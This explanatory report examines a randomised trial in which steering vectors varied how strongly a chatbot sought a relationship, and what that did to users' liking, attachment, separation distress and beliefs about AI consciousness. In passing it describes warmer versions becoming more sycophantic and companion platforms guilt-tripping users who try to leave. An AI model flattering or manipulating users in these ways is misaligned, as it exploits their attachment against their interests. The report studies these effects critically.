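# Relationship-seeking chatbots, attachment and wellbeing: the Kirk et al. randomised trial

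## The question and the design of the trial

A relationship-seeking chatbot acts like a social partner. It jokes, simulates emotion, talks about itself and shows signs of investment in the user. In the spring of 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body for research on advanced AI, had about 2,000 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned how strongly it sought a relationship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that the more relationship-seeking versions increased attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship. They also found that participants enjoyed these versions more, but by a margin that shrank over the month, and that users' psychosocial health did not improve.

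The trial asked whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship stays enjoyable and whether it benefits its users. Some earlier studies had reported better mood and less loneliness, while others had warned of emotional dependence, mostly among heavy users. Kirk and colleagues were particularly concerned with effects over time because developers train chatbots largely on people's approval of short, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months. If people like a chatbot's warmth on the first day but tire of it by the twentieth, training on first-day approval will make chatbots too warm. Several of the same researchers had already described the shift from one-off transactions to sustained social engagement in a theoretical paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues).

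### Liking and wanting

The trial takes its two central concepts, liking and wanting, from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. The two normally go together, since people pursue what they enjoy. But the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued in their incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction that the two depend on partly separate brain processes. On their account, repeated drug use makes the wanting process over-responsive to the drug and to anything associated with it, while the pleasure stays the same or fades, so an addict can crave a drug that gives little enjoyment.

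Kirk and colleagues also draw on the opponent-process theory that Richard Solomon and John Corbit published in 1974. In their theory, a pleasure sets off a counter-reaction that grows with repetition, so the pleasure dulls and its absence begins to hurt.

This is why Kirk et al. expected both dose and repetition to matter. The intensity of a stimulus shapes its initial appeal, and repeated exposure drives how liking and wanting develop afterwards. The trial needed several levels of warmth because comparing only a warm chatbot with a plain one could not show whether more warmth keeps adding appeal or starts to put people off. It also had to run for several weeks, because a single session could not show how liking and wanting develop over time.

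After each conversation, people rated how likeable and how engaging the chatbot was, which measured liking. Wanting was harder to measure. The main measure was separation distress: people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The team adapted it from research on human relationships. It fits the addiction concept loosely, because sadness at an ending is different from craving, and in Robinson and Berridge's theory wanting can occur without any feeling a person could report. The team couldn't use attendance to measure wanting either, because it was paying people to come back.

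Other research also gives reason to be careful about describing chatbot use as addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the research does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues themselves call severe dependency rare, and describe a milder and more common pattern in which an activity crowds out sleep, exercise or company. The trial measured wanting by questionnaire, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

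### How the steering vector works

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations at a chosen layer to push the model's behaviour in one direction.

To find the right numbers for the vector, the team had three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) write 5,510 test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a cold, formal, relationship-avoiding one. Another model graded the cases for coherence, relevance and naturalness, and the team kept the 89% that scored at least 7 out of 10. They then split the longer conversations at every turn, once with a history of warm replies and once with a history of cold ones, so that the vector would work with either history. That gave 16,141 training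 and test examples.

The training method was bidirectional preference optimisation. It looks for the vector *v* that minimises this quantity:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_{L+1}(r_T \mid A_L(q)+dv)}{\pi_{L+1}(r_T \mid A_L(q))}-\log\frac{\pi_{L+1}(r_O \mid A_L(q)+dv)}{\pi_{L+1}(r_O \mid A_L(q))}\right)\right)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- *q* is the user's message, *r_T* the target reply (warm) and *r_O* the opposite reply (cold).
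- *A_L(q)* is the set of activations at layer *L* when the model processes *q*.
- *π_{L+1}* stands for the rest of the model, from layer *L*+1 to the output. It assigns a probability to each reply.
- *d* is a coin toss, either 1 or −1, which decides whether the vector goes in with a plus or a minus sign.
- *β*, which the team set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may drift from the original.
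- *σ* is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- *𝔼* is the average over all the examples and coin tosses.

When *d* is 1, the first fraction compares the warm reply's probability with and without the vector, and the second does the same for the cold reply. The quantity falls when the vector makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely. When *d* is −1, the method subtracts the vector and reverses the comparison, so the quantity falls when subtraction makes the cold reply more likely and the warm one less likely. This let the trial use a single vector to produce both warm and cold versions of the chatbot.

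After training, a researcher can multiply the vector by any number before adding it. This multiplier, λ, is the dose, and the trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0, people talk to the ordinary model. Training only added or subtracted a whole copy of the vector, so half a copy might not give half the warmth, and the team had to check that separately.

To choose where to add the vector, they tried nine layers of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and seven layers of the smaller 8B version. They wanted a vector that gave strong control without garbling the text. The one they chose acted at layer 31 of the larger model and was trained for ten passes through the data.

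### Why the team did not just use prompts

Kirk et al. used a steering vector, although writing "be warm and personal" in the model's instructions would have been much easier. They expected the vector to give finer control of the dose and to be harder to override when a participant told the chatbot to behave differently. In a prompted model, such a request could undo the treatment halfway through a conversation.

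To test the first expectation, they compared the steered Llama with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were each prompted to show the same number of levels of relationship-seeking. GPT-4o graded the replies on a ten-point scale. Each unit of λ raised the steered Llama's score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent step in the prompts raised Claude's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78.

That comparison somewhat favours the vector. The steered and prompted models were different, so the gap reflects differences between models as well as methods. The team had also selected this vector partly for its steep response on the same 245 test items, using the same grader. Still, in *Psychological steering of large language models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) also found that adding vectors, which they built by a different method, beat prompting in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%, and that the control was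 roughly linear. As a side effect, the steered models' personality traits rose and fell together in patterns that depart from a standard model of human personality.

On the second expectation, the steered model kept its style when users tried to persuade it to change. The endpoints of that test were λ = −1.5 and 1.5, which is stronger steering than anyone received in the trial, so the test is weaker evidence about the versions at ±0.5.

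Braun (2026) raises a more general doubt about steering in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering vectors work on average, but their effect varies in size from one input to the next, and for many behaviours they are unreliable. This problem is probably tolerable for the trial. Most participants had 20 conversations, which averages out much of the variation, and random variation in the dose would tend to obscure differences between the groups rather than create them.

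The team ran a separate calibration study with 297 people to test whether people notice the dose. Each participant read three ready-made conversations, one each from the unsteered model, a colder version and a warmer version, and then chatted freely with a version picked at random. Participants rated each on six scales, including cold to warm, robot-like to human-like and tool to friend, and on three more for coherence, clarity and grammar. They also ranked sets of four replies, and finally talked to four versions of the model at once and ranked those.

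Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ. Coherence showed no significant linear trend between −1 and 1. The researchers also fitted a curve, which can detect a dip at both ends that a straight-line test can miss, and found minimal degradation. At ±1.5 they saw signs of declining quality, so they excluded those values from the main analysis of the calibration data and kept the trial within ±1.

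### The two studies

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen said the approach is valuable because it combines a controlled change inside the model with randomisation, which lets researchers measure what that change does to people. The institute ran two such experiments between 1 April and 25 June 2025. Both recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants earned £12 an hour.

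| | Repeated exposure study | Single exposure study |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 2,028 | 1,506 |
| Contact with the chatbot | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | one session of 30 to 40 minutes, surveys included |
| Health questionnaires | before the first conversation and after four weeks | before the session and about a month later |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | before and after | about a month later only |
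| People at the end | 1,820 | 1,303 |

Within each study the team randomised λ (which took five values), the subject of conversation, and whether the chatbot had memory of earlier conversations. Half the design covered emotional and personal matters, where people chose from 25 topics to do with health, career and relationships. The other half covered British politics, with 25 issues from YouGov polls, where the team instructed the model to argue for the proposal under discussion. In the memory condition, GPT-4o summarised a participant's earlier conversations and the chatbot received the summaries. In the other condition, every conversation started from nothing. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 in the memory condition and 33.0 in the other.

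Five doses, two topics and two memory settings make 20 combinations. If participants in the repeated exposure study were split evenly, there would be about 400 people on each dose and 100 in each combination. That is a large sample for estimating the main effects, but a smaller one for estimating effects that depend on a particular combination.

Participants in the four-week study rated the chatbot's likeability, engagingness and helpfulness after every conversation, and their mood before and after it. On Fridays they answered the attachment questions, including the one on separation distress, and said whether the AI felt more like a tool or a friend. On the final day they also answered questions about AI consciousness and could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which the team used as a behavioural sign of attachment.

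As a safeguard, the emotional group received health information pages from the NHS every week, and the political group received balanced news coverage. This slightly complicates the comparison between the two groups, because they differed in a bit more than what they talked about. Participants also had a button for reporting harm, which they used only for technical faults.

Few people dropped out. Of the 2,028 who signed up for the long study, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 91% of those reached the last day. Dropout did not differ detectably between the randomised groups in either study, so there is little reason to think that, for example, the coldest chatbot's results looked better because its unhappiest users had left.

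The team did not randomise people between the two studies. Participants came from the same pool but signed up for separate experiments, and people willing to commit to four weeks of daily conversations may differ from those who agree to a single session. Comparisons of a month's exposure with a single exposure therefore show only associations, even after adjustment for starting scores. Comparisons between doses within the long study, including how the groups changed from week to week, do not have this weakness. A trend shared by all the groups is more ambiguous, because everyone was also approaching the end of the study.

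The authors pre-registered the studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and they list where they departed from the plan. The most important departure was in how they modelled λ. They had planned to compare the two warm doses, taken together, with the two cold ones. When the responses turned out to be strongly curved, they gave priority to a model with terms for λ, λ² and λ³, alongside the subject, the memory setting, time and several interactions, with a separate starting level and slope for each person. They still report the planned comparison and say that the main findings hold in the planned model. A curve with a λ³ term has four coefficients to fit through five doses, so it will pass close to the five averages almost whatever they are, and its shape between them is mostly interpolation.

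### What else the treatment changed

As λ rose, the vector made the chatbot warmer but also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Kirk and colleagues measured sycophancy at 36.9% at λ = −1.5 and 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ. If sycophancy rose steadily, the coldest and warmest versions that participants met would have scored roughly 45% and 80%. The trial therefore cannot show whether someone who grew attached to the warm chatbot was responding to its friendliness or to its habit of agreeing.

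Warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in any model. *The geometry of yes*, a LessWrong forum post about the internal workings of sycophancy, describes research in which steering a model towards emotions such as "loving" and "happy" came with more sycophantic behaviour, while suppressing positive emotion reduced the sycophancy but made the model harsher. If warmth and agreement usually occur together, a treatment that combines them is realistic for testing how warm chatbots affect people, but poorly suited to explaining why they have those effects.

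The political conversations offer a partial check on whether agreement explains the effect of λ on liking, because a model instructed to defend one side is less free to agree with everyone. The effect did not differ detectably between political and emotional topics. This is only weak evidence against agreement as the whole explanation, because a chatbot can flatter people while arguing with them.

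When the authors give a single figure for the effect of relationship-seeking AI, it is the average of the two warm versions minus the average of the two cold ones. The unsteered model is not included, so a gap of six points could mean that warmth added six points to what an ordinary chatbot does, that coldness took six away, or some mix of the two. The separate results for each dose are more informative about what happens when a company makes its normal product friendlier.

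The team needed a model with open weights so that they could access its activations. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which was well behind the frontier even in 2025 and which they describe as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems. In response to concerns about quality, they report that its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable across the doses in the trial, which makes it unlikely that the warm or cold versions were broken. This doesn't show whether a much more capable companion would hold people's interest for longer or help them more.

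To check whether the doses were realistic, the researchers put 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 0 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). On the scale used for the steered Llama, the median 2025 model landed at about λ = 0.27. That is between the trial's unsteered version and its moderately warm one, λ = 0.5, the dose at which most of the effects on users peaked. However, chatbots that match on one automated score may still differ in conversation, and the survey does not cover later models.

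## Ratings by dose: moderate warmth had the largest effects

Averaged over the month, participants rated the two warm versions of the chatbot 7.40 points more engaging and 5.44 points more likeable than the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, with a difference of only 0.22 points.

Besides separation distress, the weekly attachment questions covered reliance on the chatbot, perceived understanding (how much people felt it understood them) and self-disclosure (how much they told it about themselves). The question on future intentions asked how likely they were to turn to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. The table compares the effect of warmth on these answers, and on three more about what AI is, with the effect of talking about emotional topics instead of political ones.

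| Outcome (points) | Warm minus cold versions | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.37 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 |
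| AI is conscious | +4.93 | not reported here |

Warmth mostly changed how people felt about the chatbot, while the topic mostly changed how they used it. The topic had a clear effect on reliance (95% interval 6.35 to 10.87), but its effect on separation distress was uncertain (−0.53 to 4.34). Some of this follows from the study's design. People disclose more when they discuss their health or relationships than when they discuss British politics, and they have less reason to rely on a political chatbot that is arguing for a proposal. The topic's effect on later intentions was at least as large as that of warmth, and the design doesn't explain it as easily.

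### How much six points is

Six points is a modest shift. The 44% of participants who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study averaged 65.6 on separation distress and the rest averaged 35.9, so the overall average was about 49. The warm versions therefore moved the average answer from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. For comparison, heavy AI users scored 11.4 points higher on the same question than people who had rarely or never used AI.

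An average also doesn't show how the change was distributed. Everyone might have moved by six points, or one person in five by thirty, and the second would be more worrying. The review that Dolan reported on describes people's involvement with chatbots as a wide spectrum, so an uneven distribution is plausible.

Participants' pay was fixed, so those who stayed to say goodbye gave up time without earning more. The moderately warm version received the most goodbyes, but the warm versions together did not differ detectably from the cold ones on this measure (p = 0.389), because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

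Kirk and colleagues suggest that these people were curious about how such a formal system would handle a social ritual. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. This is consistent with curiosity, but also with ordinary politeness that got a cold reply. Either way, some goodbyes probably had little to do with attachment.

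### The shape of the curve

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. A straight line cannot describe that pattern, but the team's three-term curve can:

$$f(\lambda)=\beta_1\lambda+\beta_2\lambda^2+\beta_3\lambda^3$$

An example with invented coefficients (12, −4 and −8) shows how the terms combine. The numbers are points above or below the unsteered model.

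| Term | λ = −1 | λ = −0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12λ | −12 | −6 | 0 | +6 | +12 |
| −4λ² | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| −8λ³ | +8 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −8 |
| Total | −8 | −6 | 0 | +4 | 0 |

Ratings rise at half a dose because the squared and cubed terms are still small compared with the linear term. At a full dose, those two terms are large enough to cancel the rise.

The example also shows why the warm-minus-cold figures are weak evidence about ordinary assistants. The warm versions average +2 and the cold ones −7, but only two points of that nine-point gap come from making the unsteered model warmer. The squared term has the same value at λ and −λ, so it cancels out of the gap. When its coefficient is negative, the unsteered model scores above the midpoint between warm and cold, and coldness accounts for more than half of the gap.

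For the intention to seek AI companionship, the trial's coefficients on the higher-order terms were negative. On the fitted curve, the two warm versions therefore raised this intention by an average of less than 2.9 points over the unsteered model, although the moderately warm one will have done better than that average. This comparison matters most to a company deciding whether to make its assistant friendlier, and the difference is much smaller than the headline 5.83.

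Comparisons with the unsteered model (λ = 0) are less reliable than those between warm and cold models. When simulated users asked for a change of style, the steered model barely changed, but the unsteered model's relationship-seeking score shifted by 4.2 points on the ten-point scale. A participant assigned to λ = 0 could therefore have changed the treatment just by asking for a friendlier chatbot, so the team concentrated on comparing warm models with cold ones.

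The differences between warm and cold chatbots look robust. They held when the researchers compared only −0.5 with 0.5 or only −1 with 1, and when they adjusted for demographics and people's prior attitudes to warm AI. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Those checks don't show exactly where ratings peak, because the trial had no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. The true maximum could be at 0.3 or at 0.7. Since the median 2025 model was at about 0.27, it isn't clear how much more appealing extra warmth would make it before ratings began to fall.

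### Why the warmest version did worse

Kirk and colleagues attribute the fall at λ = 1 to the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that people find robots unsettling when they look almost human. On this account, people won't accept a chatbot that shows excessive emotion or claims to have lived through things. They contrast this with drugs and gambling, where a larger dose typically deepens dependence, and suggest that people have some defences against overtly social AI.

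The calibration study is evidence that damaged text doesn't explain the smaller effects of the strongest steering, since coherence barely changed within the trial's range. Scores also stayed between 80.2% and 82.0% on a general-knowledge benchmark and between 89.4% and 94.2% on a set of school mathematics problems.

Fluent text can still be wrong, so coherence ratings would not reflect factual errors. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which friendlier models made more errors when giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories, especially when the user expressed vulnerability. But participants would miss many of these errors, so lost accuracy is a weak explanation for why they liked the warmest version less.

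Flattery is a more plausible explanation. Sycophancy rose with the dose, and people who enjoy some agreement may find constant agreement tiresome or insincere. The effect may also not be specific to machines, since a human stranger who gushed and confided in every conversation would put many people off. The trial had no human comparison, so it cannot separate unease about human-like machines from a general dislike of overfamiliarity.

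Chance seems a less likely explanation, because the fall appeared in several outcomes and each dose had about 400 people. But the outcomes come from the same participants, so they are not independent evidence.

### Memory

Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on most measures. But it moved people 2.98 points towards seeing the AI as a friend (0.47 to 5.50) and made AI seem 4.53 points more conscious.

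Kirk et al. think warmth may have hidden some of the benefit of memory by creating an illusion of it. Participants rated the warm versions 8.93 points more personalised than the cold ones, even when the chatbot remembered nothing. This illusion can only partly explain the result, because real memory raised the same kind of rating by about 50 points. Participants could tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but this seems not to have mattered much to them. Summaries of five- to ten-minute chats may have given the chatbot too little useful information.

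### Friend or tool, and beliefs about consciousness

Warmth shifted people's view of the AI from tool towards friend by 14.48 points (11.67 to 17.28), one of its largest effects. On average, people still placed the AI on the tool side of the scale. Their view formed within the first week and did not change after that. The size of the effect is not very surprising, since the calibration study had used a tool-to-friend scale to check that people noticed the steering, so the result partly confirms that the treatment worked.

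The consciousness questions are more interesting because they were about AI in general. Warmth raised ratings of how conscious AI seems during an interaction by 11.01 points. It also raised a combined score for five items on whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, is self-aware, and feels pleasure and pain, by 4.93 points. Most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. The warm versions simulated emotions and talked about themselves, so some participants may have believed what the chatbot said about itself.

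In the single-exposure study, warmth had no detectable effect on these beliefs, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the shift requires repeated interaction. But participants in that study answered a month after their only session, while those in the four-week study answered on their final day. A single conversation might have had an effect that wore off before anyone measured it.

Belief that AI really is conscious also rose in a straight line across the doses, with no sign of the fall seen in liking at λ = 1. Under the uncanny valley explanation, that fall could reflect either scepticism about the warmest chatbot's human-like claims or aversion to it. Scepticism should have lowered belief in AI consciousness too, so the straight line fits aversion better. People may have found the warmest version off-putting while becoming slightly more inclined to believe that systems like it have feelings.

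## Change over four weeks: did wanting separate from liking?

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting separated from liking. The two trends moved in opposite directions, but both were small, and the evidence about wanting is much weaker than the evidence about liking.

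### How the lead in enjoyment shrank

Kirk et al. call the first trend habituation, which is the weakening of a response as its cause is repeated. Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. There are 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, so the final lead was about

$$11 - 19 \times (0.17 + 0.19) \approx 4.2$$

Slightly more than half of the change came from people coming to like the cold chatbot more. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month and were still higher at the end. If both trends had continued, the warm versions' lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but the trends could just as well have levelled off.

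The gap in helpfulness ratings between the warm and cold versions did not change detectably, which suggests that people weren't simply answering every question more carelessly as the weeks passed.

Emotional topics also lost their appeal. At the first session, people found emotional conversations 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but both advantages shrank by about 0.2 points a session. By the end, emotional conversations were no more likeable than political ones and about 1.6 points less engaging. They also fell further behind on helpfulness, by 0.28 points a session. People may have run out of personal matters they wanted to discuss with a chatbot, whereas a new political issue gave them something new to argue about.

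Ratings of the warm and cold versions may also have converged because each participant talked to only one version for the month. Those who used the cold one may have come to see its manner as normal and rated it against that standard. They might still have strongly preferred the warm version if offered both. Letting participants try a second version on the last day would have helped to settle this.

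### Sadness when the conversations ended

Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week, plus 0.61 points for each unit of λ, or about 1.3 points a week for the coldest version and 2.5 for the warmest.

The two warm doses average 0.75 and the two cold ones −0.75, so the gap in separation distress between them grew by 1.5 × 0.61, or about 0.9 points a week. That adds up to 2.7 points over the three weeks between the first and last Friday surveys. The gap averaged 6.04 points over the month, so it must have been roughly 4.7 points on the first Friday and 7.4 on the last. Most of the effect of warmth was therefore present after five conversations.

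The evidence that the gap widened at all is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The model also assumes that the weekly trend changes linearly with λ, although the level of distress peaked at the moderately warm dose.

Timing is a bigger problem, because most of the overall rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break for the weekend, but on the last it meant the end of the conversations, a small income and a daily routine. In the exit survey, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, so many probably had some reason to be sad that it was over.

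The ending could have raised sadness in every group. It can't by itself have created a gap between randomly assigned groups, but it could have widened an existing one. If the warm chatbot made people slightly more attached in the first week, a real farewell would bring that out more than a weekend apart would. Attachment then need not have grown with repetition, as the comparison with addiction requires it to. Asking the same question after four weeks in a group that expected to continue would have distinguished growing attachment from the effect of the ending.

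Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement can fade while attachment grows in a healthy relationship, since long human relationships often develop that way. But they worry because perceived understanding also declined, by 1.70 points a week, with a further fall of 0.50 for each unit of λ. They describe the result as a desire for interaction that is not matched by feelings of mutual understanding.

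That is a fair description of the trend, but it is misleading about the size of the gap. Calculated as before, the warm versions' lead in perceived understanding shrank only from about 11.5 points to 9.2. People with a warm chatbot still felt much better understood at the end than people with a cold one.

The topic of conversation had clearer effects over time. Between the first week and the fourth, the gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations grew from 7.21 to 10.06 points, and the gap in self-disclosure grew from 4.15 to 9.26. Neither set of questions was about endings, so the farewell is less likely to explain these changes. People seem to have become more used to confiding in the chatbot even as those conversations became less enjoyable.

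### Saying goodbye

The optional goodbye gives some evidence that doesn't depend on people describing their feelings. After four weeks, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. The odds of saying goodbye (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) were about twice as high after the month of contact, at 0.79 compared with 0.39.

The two figures come from separate studies. People who complete a month of daily conversations may be more polite to begin with, and a month's acquaintance gives anyone more reason to be polite. The randomised comparison between warm and cold versions showed no average difference.

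Some participants may also have said goodbye because leaving without a word felt rude, which is different from wanting more contact. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that companion chatbots appear to need care as well as give it, so users can feel responsible for the chatbots' feelings. It also describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used manipulative tactics when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty. The trial's chatbot was not instructed to use such tactics, but its warm versions did simulate emotion.

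### Sorting people by their trends

Average trends can diverge even if no individual comes to want the chatbot more while liking it less. So the team estimated each participant's slopes for liking (likeability and engagingness combined) and separation distress, then grouped people by whether each slope was positive or negative.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
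| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23.0% of participants whose distress rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. That figure means little on its own, because distress rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would be in this group even if the two slopes were unrelated. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, if only weakly.

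The method also ignores the size of a change, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot. Each person's distress slope is estimated from at most four weekly answers, the last given at the farewell. The statistical model pulls uncertain individual slopes towards the average, which was upward for distress, so people whose answers showed no clear trend would tend to be counted as having rising distress.

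These problems affect every group, so the comparison between groups is more informative. The authors report a "number needed to harm" of 23: for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency pattern. Converting this back to a difference in risk gives

$$\frac{1}{23} \approx 0.043$$

or about 4 percentage points, for example 25% instead of 21%. For people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, the number was 11. That is a difference of about 9 points, though it combines the effects of warmth and topic.

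The tests were one-sided, so they checked only whether warmth made the pattern more common. When a result falls in the predicted direction, a one-sided test gives half the p-value of a two-sided test, so it passes the threshold more easily. With about 800 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from just above zero to a little over 8 points. The estimate is one extra case per 23 people, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as one per 12 or as low as one per several hundred. The authors describe this analysis as exploratory.

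The researchers also compared the size of the gap between each person's two slopes and found larger gaps among people given companion-like treatments. This addresses the worry that slopes barely above or below zero produced the result. But it adds little evidence about individuals, because the average of everyone's gaps equals the gap between the average trends, which was already known.

"One extra case per 23" could result from a slight shift in everybody's slopes that pushed a few people across zero, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot made one person dependent and left 22 unaffected. The "harm" is only a combination of two trends in questionnaire answers, whereas in medicine the number needed to harm usually counts events such as strokes or serious side effects.

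### Was it wanting?

The team pre-registered separation distress as its measure of wanting. But a question about sadness arguably fits Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory better than Robinson and Berridge's theory, in which wanting need not be conscious.

Liking could account for some of the average 6-point gap in distress at the ending, because people are sorrier to lose something they enjoy, and participants enjoyed the warm versions more throughout. But it can't easily explain why the gap grew by 2.7 points while the lead in enjoyment shrank. The case that wanting separated from liking therefore depends heavily on that growth, much of which may be a reaction to the farewell.

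In the weekly survey, the team also asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between the daily sessions. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of wanting. The team combined the answers with those to a question about using the AI's information or advice to form a reliance score. Warmth raised that score by 2.71 points, less than half its effect on separation distress. If the warm chatbot had created a strong craving, the effect on reliance would probably have been larger.

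The trial's best evidence for wanting is probably the effect of warmth on people's intention to seek AI companionship. But the survey question was about AI companionship in general, and people can plan to use something again because they found it worthwhile. The trial also measured this intention only once, at the end, so the results can't show whether it kept growing as enjoyment fell.

In her talk, Gausen summarised the result as "liking decreases while wanting increases" and said that people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. That goes beyond the data. The trial fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so the increase was in their stated intention to seek companionship. Enjoyment fell only for the warm versions, by a few points.

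### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether words like "attachment" and "addiction" fit any use of chatbots. The review of 12 studies that Dolan reported on, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, was sceptical of both terms because it applied strict definitions. Under these definitions, people must want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Problematic use means losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. The authors had lost their original search records and reconstructed the set of studies, which they describe as non-exhaustive, so the review is a critical reading of only part of the literature.

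De Freitas uses the same four markers but reaches the opposite conclusion about attachment, arguing that users of companion apps show all four. According to the HBS AI Institute, one study he cites followed 14 users of Replika, a companion app, who built conversations with it into their routines at lunch or before bed. In another, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

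This disagreement is partly about who is in the studies. People who choose a companion app and keep using it are likely to include those most inclined to bond with one, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a warm chatbot affects an average adult. The trial avoids that problem through random assignment, but it only partly covers the four attachment functions. It measured sadness at separation and turning to AI for support, but had no clear measure of a secure base. Its results can reasonably be called "attachment" in the everyday sense, but they don't establish attachment in the strict sense.

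The case for addiction is weaker still. Participants talked for 5 to 10 minutes on a schedule that the researchers set and paid them to follow. They had little chance to lose control of their use, and such short conversations could hardly take much time from sleep or friends. So the trial could not have detected the main signs of addiction, even if a warm chatbot can cause them.

Users' own reports are better evidence of compulsive use. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. They distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". These accounts show that some people feel unable to stop, but they cannot show how common this is or whether a chatbot's warmth caused it, because the sample includes only people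 who already consider themselves addicted.

It is also unclear whether distress at losing a chatbot is a symptom of anything. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026) describes research that interprets discomfort when AI is unavailable as a sign of a deeper emotional bond, but *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) notes that distress may be an expected response to the sudden loss of a support service. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved even a change in their companion's personality after an update.

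An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), proposes looking at what happens after a person loses an AI relationship. It describes a possible problem in which someone repeatedly fails to adapt to the loss of one particular AI relationship and has lasting distress or disruption to daily life. This is a hypothesis to test and not an established syndrome. The trial recorded sadness on the last day, so its data can't show whether a person forgot the chatbot within days or missed it for months.

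The editorial also describes a more thorough questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. Its 15 items separately measure emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. The trial's single question about sadness can't distinguish between these.

Kirk and colleagues qualify the comparison with addiction because the response to the strongest dose was weaker, and because severe dependency involves continuing despite harm, whereas they found an absence of benefit. They therefore think displacement of healthier activities is a better model. They add that their general-population sample doesn't rule out direct harm to vulnerable users, and call for research comparing heavy AI use with clinical markers of dependence.

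### What follows for training on first impressions

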